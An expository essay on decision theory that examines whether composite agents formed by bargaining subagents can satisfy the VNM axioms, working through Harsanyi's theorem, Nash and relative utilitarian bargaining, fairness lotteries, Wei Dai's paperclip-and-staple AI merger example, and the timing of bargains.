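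Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe the same judgement with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long. They point out that it conflicts with State Dominance, a principle that sounds even harder to deny: if one option has an outcome at least as good as another's however the world turns out, it is at least as good overall. Suppose the alternative to a coin toss is to give the kidney to the first patient. If the coin lands heads, the first patient gets the kidney either way. If it lands tails, the toss gives it to the second patient, which is equally good. So by State Dominance the toss can't be better.

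Supporters of the toss therefore can't simply borrow the usual alternatives to expected utility. A popular one, rank-dependent utility theory, fits Allais's gambles by letting the weight of an outcome depend on how it ranks among the others. Bradley and Stefánsson note that a society that compares its options this way still satisfies State Dominance, so it can't prefer the toss. They also consider attributing the unusual attitude to the patients instead. If each patient valued a half chance of the kidney at 0.6, the toss would be worth 1.2 in total and a sure gift only 1, so an agent that added up their utilities would toss the coin. But each patient would then violate the VNM axioms, so this moves the problem from the composite to its parts.

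Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the axioms that apply to individuals also apply to society. One argument was that any reason to toss the coin once is also a reason to toss it again after somebody wins, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer that once the first citizen has won the toss, the second has had a fair chance and no longer has an equal claim. To act on this, society has to let the past toss affect its later preferences.

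Harsanyi also argued that we don't need official lotteries, because our genes and life histories already come from "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If randomising made things fairer, he suggested, a government should want to shuffle people's genes. Epstein and Segal reply that their axiom recommends a toss only between options that are tied, and after nature's lottery the options may no longer be tied. They also argue against him with a case in which transplants are free and safe, and a government could force a randomly chosen person to swap a healthy organ for a stranger's failing one. A government that only adds up utilities would be indifferent between doing this and leaving the illness where it fell, but in Epstein and Segal's model this second lottery can make things worse.

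The reply works, but someone has to decide which past lotteries count and what weight each person had at the start. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that their model doesn't settle this. The same question arises for Alice and Bob. If Bob's 80% chance of California counts in Alice's favour, perhaps his luck in finding his last job should count as well. Garrabrant's story starts when the couple begin to plan, but nothing in their utilities makes that the right starting point.

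Peitler argues that fairness doesn't require equal chances. On this view, an arbitrator is fair if they give everyone's interests equal consideration. The arbitrator may give a whole dollar to one of two people if the rule would equally permit giving it to the other. Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. This is weak support, because most of those disputes presumably depend on who is right, whereas in Diamond's example both people have equally good claims.

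A better test is a case where the claims are equal. In 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck. The judge at his trial said that the victims should have been chosen by lot. As Epstein and Segal recount, he reasoned that drawing lots puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and also guards against partiality. Peitler can accept the point about partiality but sets it aside, since an ideal arbitrator is unbiased. The disagreement is about whether equal footing would still be a reason to draw lots if there were no partiality to guard against.

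Garrabrant's example separates these reasons better than a coin toss does. Peitler's other explanations of why we like the toss don't apply to Alice and Bob, who have no arbitrator and no tie, and whose uncertainty comes from an employer, not from a procedure they chose. Anyone who still thinks they should go to Atlanta must think that Bob's unrealised chance of California matters in itself. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, Garrabrant holds this view in general, and thinks utility theory's mistake is to assume that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it learns that they aren't actual.

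The example relies on the couple being unable to compensate each other. Suppose Bob could transfer utility to Alice one for one, through money or housework. If the offer fell through, they could move to Boston and Bob could transfer 0.4 to her. Alice would have 0.7 and Bob 0.4, which is better for both than Atlanta's 0.6 and 0.3. Garrabrant agrees that they should maximise the sum of their utilities in that case. He chose the example of where to live because full compensation is unlikely for such a big decision. His argument therefore applies to composites whose parts can't easily compensate one another, which includes many divided minds but perhaps fewer firms.

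### Can we save the axiom by redescribing the outcomes?

The philosopher John Broome defends independence by counting the fairness of a draw as part of its outcomes, so that "lost a fair toss" differs from "was passed over". Bradley and Stefánsson call this a common response to Diamond. Suppose the bargaining pair gives a utility of 1 to either person getting the ticket outright and 1.1 to either person getting it in a fair toss. The toss is then worth 1.1, and preferring it to either sure option doesn't violate independence.

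A commenter on Garrabrant's essay proposed the same treatment for Alice and Bob, in which the couple's utility function could depend on whether Bob gets the offer. For instance, they could use Bob's utilities if he gets it and Alice's if he doesn't. With an 80% chance of the offer, the plan with Atlanta as the fallback is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and the plan with Boston is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. So the couple choose Atlanta, as Garrabrant says they should, and they maximise expected utility.

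But this works only for some chances of the offer. If the chance is 20%, the Nash product is 0.252 with Boston as the fallback and 0.2376 with Atlanta, so the couple should plan on Boston. Atlanta still has the higher utility under the new function, 0.68 to 0.44. No other choice of numbers would help, because whichever city has the higher utility when there is no offer is the better fallback at every q below 1, whereas the Nash product is higher with Boston when q is below 2/7 and with Atlanta when q is above it. To match the Nash product, the outcome would have to specify how likely the offer had been, and "Atlanta, after missing an offer that was 80% likely" would need a different utility from "Atlanta, after missing an offer that was 20% likely".

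Bradley and Stefánsson favour a theory in which people and planners can care about chances directly. They argue that it explains Diamond's judgement with fewer special assumptions than its rivals need. They also warn that saying "redescribe the outcomes" leaves open how to do it and whether we can do it without contradiction.

The VNM axioms cover every lottery over the outcomes, including sure options. This is a difficulty if "the first person wins a fair toss" is an outcome, because the pair must then have a preference about getting it with certainty. A toss that the first person is certain to win is not fair, so the axioms require a preference about an option that cannot exist.

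The other cost is that the axiom may no longer rule anything out. Label each ticket outcome with the odds of the lottery it came from, and let the utility of "someone gets the ticket, in a lottery with odds p and 1 − p" be p(1 − p). The expected utility of that lottery is then

p × p(1 − p) + (1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

which is exactly the Nash product. The rule that violated independence at the beginning now maximises expected utility, although the pair's choices haven't changed. The trick is general. Take any ranking of lotteries by a score, label every outcome with the lottery that produced it, and use that lottery's score as the outcome's utility. If the group's choices also vary with the menu, add the menu to the label. No choice could then violate the axiom.

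*On The Independence Axiom* concludes that independence has two versions. The broad version, which allows anything into the description of an outcome, is true of every agent and so gives no guidance. The narrow version, about things like money and years of life, can be false, and people violate it in Allais's gambles.

A reasonable middle course is to include a feature of the procedure in an outcome's description only if at least one subagent cares about it. If losing a fair toss is worth 0.1 to the loser, the two people's utilities sum to 1.1 after a toss and 1 after a gift, so even a pair that only adds up utilities will toss the coin. But in the ticket problem, each person assigned 1 to winning and 0 to losing, however the ticket was allocated. Since neither cares about the toss itself, the outcome descriptions don't change under this restriction, and a pair that ranks lotteries by the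 Nash product still violates independence.

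## Build a composite that satisfies every axiom

It is easy to build a composite that satisfies all four VNM axioms if it can serve just one subagent. If Ana makes every decision for a couple, the couple maximises her expected utility and so satisfies the axioms. It is harder to satisfy them while acting for both people. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, worked out what such a composite has to look like.

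### Harsanyi's theorem

In its usual modern form, the theorem has three premises:

- Every subagent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms.
- The composite's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
- The composite follows every unanimous preference. If all the subagents like L at least as much as M, so does the composite, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers L, the composite strictly prefers L.

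It follows that the composite maximises the expected value of

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

for some positive weights w₁ to wₙ. The converse is also true, since any composite that maximises such a sum satisfies the axioms and follows unanimous preferences.

Harsanyi's original third premise was weaker and only required the composite to be indifferent whenever all the subagents were. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, points out that a composite could meet this requirement by maximising the negative of the sum of its subagents' utilities, and so working against all of them. The stronger premise rules this out.

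Hänni lists many groups to which the theorem might apply, from alien species with a common project to a person torn between moral theories. But he suspects that some composites, probably including human minds, have preferences that they don't hold on behalf of any part. Such a composite would fail the third premise. A small failure doesn't matter much, because *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a composite that nearly follows unanimous preferences has a utility function that is nearly a weighted sum.

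### A proof with four places to live

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove the theorem in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* with an example of dividing fruit between two people. The same method works for Ana and Ben, whose utilities are (1, 0) for the city, (0.8, 0.6) for the town, (0, 1) for the farm and (0, 0) for the flat. Suppose the couple satisfies the VNM axioms and so has a utility function W. We can set W to 0 at the flat and call its value w at the city and v at the farm.

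1. A coin toss between the town and the flat is worth 0.4 to Ana and 0.3 to Ben.
2. A lottery with a 40% chance of the city, a 30% chance of the farm and a 30% chance of the flat is also worth 0.4 to Ana and 0.3 to Ben.
3. Both people are indifferent between these two lotteries, so the couple must be indifferent too.
4. The two lotteries therefore have the same expected value of W, which means that ½W(town) = 0.4w + 0.3v.
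5. Doubling both sides gives W(town) = 0.8w + 0.6v, which is Ana's utility times w plus Ben's utility times v.

We can do this for any other place by replacing 0.8 and 0.6 with that place's utilities. Both weights are positive because Ana prefers the city to the flat while Ben has no preference between them, and Ben prefers the farm to the flat while Ana has no preference between them.

If w and v are both 0.5, the couple has to value the town at 0.7. A couple that valued it at 0.75 would strictly prefer the first lottery to the second, although neither person does.

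This proof is easy because Ana and Ben each have a favourite that the other finds no better than the flat. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar unstated assumption, that we can freely recombine what happens to different people. Hänni gives a short proof that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose that the composite's utility function is not a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities plus a constant. Then, by linear algebra, we can shift probability among the outcomes so that the composite's expected utility changes but no subagent's does. If we make a small shift of this kind to a lottery that gives every outcome the same chance, every subagent is indifferent to the change but the composite is not, which contradicts the third premise. For Ana and Ben, the shift takes probability from the city and the farm in the ratio 4 to 3, and gives it to the town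 and the flat in the ratio 5 to 2.

### The argument moves to the weights

Peitler and Schlag (2024) observe in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi proved weights must exist but didn't identify them. Suppose Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w. The city then scores w, the town 0.6 + 0.2w and the farm 1 − w. The couple choose the farm if w is below 1/3, the town if it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and the city if it is above 3/4. They satisfy every axiom whatever the value of w. Since w determines where they live, Ana and Ben have good reason to argue about it.

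Agreeing on a place doesn't settle that argument, because even if they choose the town, by Nash's rule or any other, w could still be anything from 1/3 to 3/4. If a house worth (1, 0.35) later goes on sale, it scores higher than the town only if w is above 5/9, so a couple with w = 0.5 would turn it down and a couple with w = 0.7 would buy it.

Peitler and Schlag give an example in which changing the weights reverses a policy. A monopolist with no production costs sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If the law lets it charge them different prices, it charges students $20 and adults $35. Otherwise it charges everyone $30. Consumer surplus is the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond the price.

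| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Sum in dollars | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.50 |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.39 |

The last column divides each group's surplus by what it would be if the product were free. A single price is better when surplus is measured in dollars, but different prices are better after this rescaling. The adults could compensate the students for their loss under a single price and still be better off, but governments rarely arrange such payments. Both measures are weighted sums, so the VNM axioms don't determine which to use.

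Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem assumes or proves that we can compare people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it does neither. Harsanyi thought that anyone who satisfies the theorem's premises must act *as if* such comparisons made sense, much as a rational gambler must act as if they had probabilities in mind. That is enough for a composite agent, because its exchange rate between Ana's utility and Ben's only describes how it chooses.

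A weighted sum can still favour equality in one sense. If two people divide one unit of money and each has square-root utility, an equal split gives a total utility of 1.41, while giving everything to one person gives 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use cases like this to show that, under the theorem, a group's attitude to inequality depends on its members' attitudes to risk. But spreading the same total utility, or chances of it, more evenly does not raise the sum. Anyone who agrees with Diamond that fairness can be a reason to prefer a draw has to reject the premise that the composite satisfies independence.

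### Averaging the product overrides what everyone wants

There is a tempting way to keep both the VNM axioms and the Nash product. We saw with the concert ticket that a composite satisfies all four axioms if it multiplies its subagents' utilities within each outcome first and averages over chance afterwards. But compare a sure option worth 0.4 to each of two subagents with a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1):

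| | Sure (0.4, 0.4) | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| First subagent's expected utility | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second subagent's expected utility | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Product of the expectations | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Expectation of the product | 0.16 | 0 |

Both subagents prefer the toss, but the composite chooses the sure option. It would even choose a sure (0.01, 0.01), which scores 0.0001, so its subagents could lose 98% of what the toss offers them.

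The two products differ because the expected product depends on whether the subagents do well at the same time. If heads gave (1, 1) and tails gave (0, 0), each subagent would still expect 0.5, but the expected product would be 0.5 instead of 0. The composite would prefer this new toss to the original even though every subagent is indifferent between them, so it fails even Harsanyi's weaker premise.

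This composite does follow unanimous preferences about sure outcomes, at least when all the utilities are positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention philosophers who would keep the unanimity premise for outcomes but drop it for lotteries. A government might have a reason to do that if it cares about where people end up and wants to avoid leaving anyone with nothing. Subagents who have to consent to the composite don't have that reason, because each of them expects to do worse.

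Multiplying makes more sense for one decision-maker weighing the features of an option. Bossert and Peters derive a product from conditions, one of which is roughly that the worst level of any one feature ruins the whole option, however good the rest is. For example, a sailing holiday needs both a boat and wind. Features have no preferences over lotteries, so there is no unanimous preference to override.

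### Peitler's rescaled sum

If we have to add utilities, we still need weights, which the relative utilitarian rule gets from its rescaling. Peitler proves that this is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, invariance, the two conditions on randomising, and weaker forms of Nash's symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The weaker symmetry requires only that if swapping the subagents leaves the menu unchanged, it also leaves the set of chosen options unchanged.

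We can follow Peitler's proof for two subagents with Ana and Ben. The largest sum they can reach is 1.4, at the town.

1. Imagine a menu without lotteries that contains (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). Pareto optimality leaves only the last two, and by symmetry the couple must choose both.
2. Now add all the lotteries. Since the couple can't benefit from randomising, they still choose (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1).
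3. A couple that chooses both must also choose every mixture of the two. These mixtures form a line on which the utilities always add up to 1.4.
4. Everything that Ana and Ben can really reach is on this imaginary menu, and their best possible utilities are 1 in both cases. So the weaker independence condition lets us remove the unreachable options, and the couple choose whatever is left of the line. Only the town is left.

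Nash's proof also starts from a symmetric menu, but its symmetry condition selects a single point. Here all points on the line are tied, because a group that gains nothing from randomising has no reason to prefer the middle of the line to its ends.

Peitler also lets the subagents have unequal bargaining power by multiplying their rescaled utilities by fixed weights. To derive this version, Peitler replaces symmetry with two conditions that resemble the VNM axioms of continuity and independence.

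The subagents can reach the option that maximises the rescaled sum even if an arbitrator doesn't know their utilities, as long as they know each other's. In Peitler's protocol, everyone proposes an option and states how good it is for each person on a scale from 0 to 1. If two proposals differ, the one with the higher total goes to a vote. Anyone who votes against it gets a gamble instead. Their chance of getting their favourite option equals the number the proposal gave them, and if they lose the gamble, everyone gets the disagreement outcome. Proposers therefore don't benefit from exaggerating. If Ana proposed the city and claimed it was worth 0.9 to Ben when it was worth less, Ben would vote against it and take a 90% chance of the farm.

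### Why the rescaling depends on the menu

Under this rule, an extra option that nobody chooses can change which of two others the couple prefer. Ana's and Ben's utilities have no common unit, so the rule divides each person's utility by the utility of their best available option. While the farm is for sale, Ben's highest available utility is 1 and the couple maximise a + b. If somebody else buys it, his best option is the town, which gives him 0.6, and the couple maximise a + b/0.6. On any one menu the couple maximise the expected value of a single utility function, but no single function works for both menus.

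Peitler and Schlag show that a group can't avoid every dependence of this kind. No rule for ranking lotteries can satisfy the VNM axioms, follow unanimous preferences, treat people equally, and ignore both what else is on the menu and what people think of options that aren't on it. Suppose we may consider only the city and the town. All we know is that Ana prefers the city and Ben prefers the town, so if we treat the people and the places equally, we have to call it a tie. The same reasoning makes the city tie with a shabbier town worth (0.7, 0.5). The two towns must then tie with each other, although both people prefer the better one.

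One solution is to let the menu matter, which gives Peitler's rule. The other is to rescale each subagent's utility by the best and worst of *all possible* options, available or not, so that the exchange rate stays the same from menu to menu. Peitler and Schlag argue for considering unavailable options with an example, originally Pearce's, about five children. Under plan x, four of them get 1001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under plan y, the four get 1000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we rescale by this menu alone, each of the four scores 1 under x and 0 under y, and the fifth scores 0 under x and 1 under y, so x wins by 4 to 1. But the possible options might also include the death of any of the other four. If we rescale by those too, and an extra toy is worth a thousandth of the distance from the worst possibility to the best, x still scores 4 but y scores almost 5.

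The fixed scale needs a list of everything possible, and the subagents have reason to argue about what goes on it. Adding something wonderful for Ben would stretch his scale, so everything else he wants would count for less. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each problem could justify almost any choice. They recommend the menu version for bargaining, where options that somebody would never accept arguably shouldn't affect what is fair, and the fixed version for government policy. But a composite that must satisfy the axioms with one set of preferences for every menu needs the fixed version or some other weights that don't change with the menu.

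### Paperclips and staples

So far we have assumed that the subagents are willing to have their utilities added up. In *trade or merge?* (2008), posted to a mailing list about advanced AI, Wei Dai suggested that AIs might agree to this. Two AIs that wanted to cooperate could build a third to maximise a weighted average of their utilities, and transfer everything they owned to it. They would only need to check the new AI once, while building it, whereas trading partners have to keep negotiating and enforcing contracts. Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge into one this way.

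Two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found a problem using the example of two AIs, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each has a utility of 1 if its product makes up at least 60% of the accessible universe and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war.

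Suppose that a merged AI would have a 51% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 49% chance if it pursued staples.

| The merged AI's plan | Paperclip maker | Staple maker | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue paperclips | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Pursue staples | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin to decide | 0.255 | 0.245 | 0.50 | 0.062 |

An AI that adds the two utilities makes paperclips and no staples. The staple maker can predict this, so it refuses to merge if it would have even a 10% chance of winning a war. Suppose the paperclip maker would also have a 10% chance. Both would then be much better off with the coin toss than with a war, but this AI won't toss the coin, because that would lower its expected utility from 0.51 to 0.50.

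Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If paperclips get a weight of 0.49 and staples a weight of 0.51, both goals score 0.2499 and the merged AI is willing to toss a coin. But if it then learns that the chance for paperclips is really 52%, it will pursue only paperclips. The relative utilitarian rule produces a tie automatically. When scores are measured from the 10% chance of success that each AI would have in a war, every lottery over the two goals that both AIs would accept has the same score. The rule therefore permits a fair toss, but it also permits pursuing paperclips with a probability of 79%, which leaves the staple maker with a 10.3% chance of success, hardly better than a war. No weights can make an AI that maximizes a weighted sum strictly prefer the toss, because the toss's score is an average of the two goals' scores and can't exceed the higher one.

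Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an irrational one, and that we need a broader notion of rationality for agents that represent groups. In his second example the AIs have different beliefs, which creates a further problem for adding up their utilities. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007) recount in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* that Harsanyi's result doesn't extend to expected-utility maximisers who disagree about probabilities.

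### Toss the coin first

One reply to the paperclip example is that the two AIs can toss the coin before they merge, so the merged AI doesn't have to. They can hand their resources to someone they both trust, toss a coin they both trust, and then build an AI that wants only paperclips or only staples, depending on the result. Before the toss, the paperclip maker has a 25.5% chance of getting what it wants and the staple maker has a 24.5% chance, so both agree.

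The AI that they build *after* the toss satisfies every axiom, since it maximises one utility function, but the pair that agrees to the toss does not. The pair could have built either AI outright, yet it prefers a lottery between them, just as the pair with the concert ticket preferred a coin toss to handing the ticket over. The preference is strict, because the two AIs would agree to the toss even if it used up enough resources to cut both chances of success by a tenth. They would then still expect 0.23 and 0.22, well above the 0.1 that each could expect from a war.

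The reply refutes Dai's conclusion that the AIs have to build an AI that violates independence. His point about groups still holds, because the founders' joint decision to let a coin choose the new AI's goal violates independence.

Tossing a coin to choose the goal can also waste opportunities. If Ana and Ben tossed a coin to decide whose utility function to follow, they would end up in the city or on the farm, and each would have an expected utility of 0.5. If they maximized the equally weighted sum of their utilities instead, they would choose the town, which gives them 0.8 and 0.6. Similarly, an AI that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to make staples, even when doing so wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips it could make. The founders could avoid this second kind of waste by tossing a coin for the weights, with 0.99 going to the winner's goal and 0.01 to the loser's.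 The AI they built would then meet all three of Harsanyi's premises, although the founders' preference for the toss would still violate independence.

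## Decide when the subagents bargain: once over a whole plan, or choice by choice

Subagents can bargain over each choice as it comes up, or once over a policy, a plan that covers every situation that may arise. The timing can matter as much as the bargaining rule. If they use Nash's rule once to choose a policy, everything the composite does under that policy fits a single utility function. If they use the same rule for each choice separately, the composite's choices may not fit any single utility function, and all the subagents can end up worse off.

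### The desk and the bicycle

Suppose a neighbour is giving away a desk and a bicycle. Ana and Ben can have them if they agree on who gets what, and otherwise both go to charity. The desk is worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and the bicycle is worth 2 to Ana and 3 to Ben. Getting both is worth 5 to either of them. They can't share an item or compensate each other, but they can toss coins to decide who gets what.

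If they bargain over the desk alone and Ana gets it with probability p, the Nash product is 3p × 2(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. So they toss a coin, which is worth 1.5 to Ana and 1 to Ben. They then toss another coin for the bicycle, which is worth 1 to Ana and 1.5 to Ben. Each expects 2.5 in total.

If they bargain over both items at once, they have these options:

| Allocation | Ana | Ben | Product |
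|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets both | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana gets the desk, Ben the bicycle | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Ana gets the bicycle, Ben the desk | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben gets both | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A coin toss for each item | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

No lottery has a product above 9, so Ana takes the desk and Ben takes the bicycle, without a coin toss. Both are better off by 0.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same results in all three bargains.

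The waste comes from using different exchange rates in the two bargains, since neither coin toss wasted anything on its own. In the desk bargain, Ana gains 3 units of utility for every 2 that Ben gives up, and in the bicycle bargain she gains 2 for every 3 he gives up. Both would therefore be better off if Ana traded her half chance of the bicycle for Ben's half chance of the desk, because each would give up something worth 1 and receive something worth 1.5.

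### Why a single bargain maximises a weighted sum

Every policy gives each subagent an expected utility. The subagents can randomize between any two policies before they start, so the set of reachable utility pairs is convex.

Now compare this set with the set of all pairs that would be better for both subagents than the one they agreed on. The second set is convex too. If the bargain wasted nothing, the two sets don't overlap, and we can always draw a straight line between two convex sets that don't overlap. The line passes through the agreed pair and has the equation

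w₁a + w₂b = constant

where neither weight is negative. Every reachable pair lies on the line or below it, so the agreed policy maximises w₁a + w₂b. With more than two subagents, a flat surface called a supporting hyperplane replaces the line.

Under Nash's rule, we can also work out the weights. Call the agreed pair (a*, b*), and suppose the subagents mix in a tiny chance of some other reachable pair (a, b). The product changes in proportion to

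(a − a*)/(a* − a₀) + (b − b*)/(b* − b₀)

This can't be positive, because the product is already as high as possible. So the agreed policy maximises a weighted sum in which each subagent's weight is one over its gain. For the desk and the bicycle, both gains are 3, so the weights are equal and each item goes to whoever values it more. When Ana and Ben chose the town, their gains were 0.8 and 0.6, which gives Ana 3/7 of the total weight. A weighted sum selects the town when her share is between 1/3 and 3/4.

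*"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) shows that if an option maximises a positively weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, it is also the agreement under a weighted Nash rule, provided that everyone gains from it. Each subagent's bargaining power is proportional to its weight times its gain. For example, a couple that chooses the town because it has the highest a + b makes the same choice as a couple that bargains with Ana holding 57% of the power. Someone who sees only that choice can't tell whether the couple maximised the sum or bargained.

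Next, we can divide the policy into separate situations. If situation s arises with probability pₛ and the policy then gives the subagents aₛ and bₛ, the weighted sum for the whole policy is the total over all situations of

pₛ(w₁aₛ + w₂bₛ)

The composite's choice in one situation doesn't restrict its choices in others, so to maximise the total, it must maximise the part in brackets in every situation that has a chance of arising, always with the same weights. A composite that follows the policy therefore acts like an agent with the utility function w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. Harsanyi's theorem describes the same kind of agent, but it assumes that the composite satisfies the VNM axioms. Here we assumed only that the subagents chose among complete policies and settled on a Pareto-efficient one.

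### What the weights leave open

The weights don't always determine the choice. In the concert ticket example, the two people have equal weights, so the weighted sum scores the coin toss the same as giving the ticket to either person. The pair strictly prefers the toss only when it chooses a policy by the Nash product.

A weight can also be zero. Suppose Ana can get a utility of 1 while Ben gets anything up to 0.5, and raising Ben's utility by a further x lowers Ana's by x². At (1, 0.5), neither can gain without the other losing. But if Ben's utility has any positive weight, some small x raises the weighted sum, because x² is much smaller than x. So (1, 0.5) maximizes the sum only when Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is 0, and with those weights (1, 0) gives the same sum.

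*"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations* solves this by maximising in rounds, first for Ana and then, among her best options, for Ben. A composite that ranked all lotteries this way would violate continuity, like the earlier composite in which one subagent counts only when the other is indifferent. Nash's rule avoids the problem whenever both subagents gain, because it weights each subagent by one over their gain, which is never zero.

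### A piano changes who gets the desk

The weights depend on what the subagents are bargaining over. Suppose the neighbour adds a piano, which goes to Ana because it is worth 9 to her and nothing to Ben. If Ana also gets the desk and Ben gets the bicycle, their utilities are 12 and 3, and the product is 36. If Ben gets both the desk and the bicycle, their utilities are 9 and 5, and the product is 45. So under Nash's rule, the desk now goes to Ben.

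Suppose instead that Ana already owns the piano and would keep it if the talks failed. Her utility at the disagreement point is then 9, so the piano isn't part of her gain, and she gets the desk again.

| What they bargain over | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Desk's weighted value to Ana | Desk's weighted value to Ben | Who gets the desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Coin toss |
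| Desk, bicycle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | Ana |
| Desk, bicycle, piano | 9 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Ben |
| Desk, bicycle (Ana owns the piano) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | Ana |

The last two rows differ only in the piano's legal status. Ana has the piano in both, and neither person's tastes changed. To say what the couple prefers, we need to know which things they are bargaining over and which they already have.

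We can turn the piano into a violation of independence by adding a coin. If it lands heads, the neighbour gives them the desk and the bicycle to divide. If it lands tails, Ana gets the piano and that's all. They must agree on a plan before the toss, or they get nothing either way. Compare two plans for heads:

- Ana gets the desk and Ben gets the bicycle, which is worth (3, 3) if it happens. With the piano on tails, the whole plan is worth (6, 1.5), and the product is 9.
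- Ben gets both, which is worth (0, 5) if it happens. With the piano on tails, the whole plan is worth (4.5, 2.5), and the product is 11.25.

Without the coin, the products are 9 and 0, so the couple prefer the first division. When a fair coin decides whether they get the division or the piano, they prefer the second division.

The piano also changes the result under the other rules that avoid a common scale. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, Ana's chance of getting the desk falls from 1 to about 0.58. Under the relative utilitarian rule, the desk goes to Ben, because Ana's best possible utility is now 14 and the desk is a small part of it. The raw sum gives the desk to Ana in every case.

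### Bargaining before or after the coin lands

Suppose chance will decide which of two menus the subagents face, and they can bargain either before or after they find out. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) asked which bargaining rules make this timing harmless. A rule is linear if bargaining early gives everyone the same expected utility as waiting. Concavity is a weaker condition, which requires only that bargaining early gives nobody less expected utility than waiting.

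Myerson proved that any linear rule satisfying Pareto optimality must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, with fixed weights. If the rule is only concave but also satisfies Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must either maximise such a sum or equalise people's gains.

To see the difference, suppose the neighbour will toss a coin and give away only the desk or only the bicycle:

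| Rule | Bargain after the toss | Bargain before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1.25, 1.25) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Equal gains | (1.2, 1.2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Raw sum | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Waiting to bargain is harmless only under the raw sum. Under the other two rules, both people do better by bargaining first, so they at least agree about when to bargain.

Ana and Ben may disagree about when to bargain under Nash's rule if one side of the coin gives Ana the piano. If they wait until after the flip, they have nothing to discuss on tails, and on heads they give her the desk. Ana then expects 6 and Ben 1.5. If they bargain first, Ana expects 4.5 and Ben 2.5. So Ana wants to wait and Ben doesn't, and they would have to settle this before they could start bargaining.

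Linearity is much like the VNM independence axiom, since both require that what you choose if a coin lands heads doesn't depend on what you would have got on tails. Myerson's theorem therefore derives Harsanyi's weighted sum in a different way, and it requires the same exchange rate between people's utilities.

In *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018), Baris looked for a version that needs no exchange rate. Keeping Nash's other three conditions but replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weak form of linearity leaves only the relative utilitarian rule. Baris argues that this rule, unlike Nash's and Kalai-Smorodinsky, is efficient ex ante when the subagents face a lottery over future bargaining problems. In Peitler's explanation of the central condition, an arbitrator makes a plan covering every menu that might come up, and the plan's expected utilities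 must be the solution for the expected menu.

The condition has to be weak because the relative rule's weights change with the menu. When only one item is available, the rule is indifferent about who gets it. So if Ana and Ben wait for the neighbour's toss, the rule permits both the efficient division and giving each item to the person who values it less. Waiting is harmless if the ratio between Ana's and Ben's best possible gains is the same on every menu, which isn't true here.

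Subagents sometimes have to bargain early to reach any agreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of using advanced AI to secure 10,000 units of resources, with the loser left with 1 unit. If each cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather agree to take 5,000 each. But a country whose chance of winning exceeds about 92% prefers the gamble to an even split, and a country that has already won gains nothing by sharing.

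### Fix the weights before you know what they will cost you

In *Gains from trade*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong extended the idea of early bargaining to agents who will probably meet again but don't know how often or in what circumstances. He argued that they should choose a common scale for their utilities at the start, then maximise the sum whenever they meet.

On Armstrong's scale, an agent's utility is 0 if there is no deal and 1 if it gets full control of the other agent's decisions. His example is a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that owns at most one leaf. Because the republic has almost nothing to gain from the slug, while the slug has a galaxy to gain, the scale enormously magnifies the republic's utility and shrinks the slug's to almost nothing. The republic therefore gets nearly all the weight, which Armstrong thinks is realistic because a powerful party wouldn't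 agree to equal weights.

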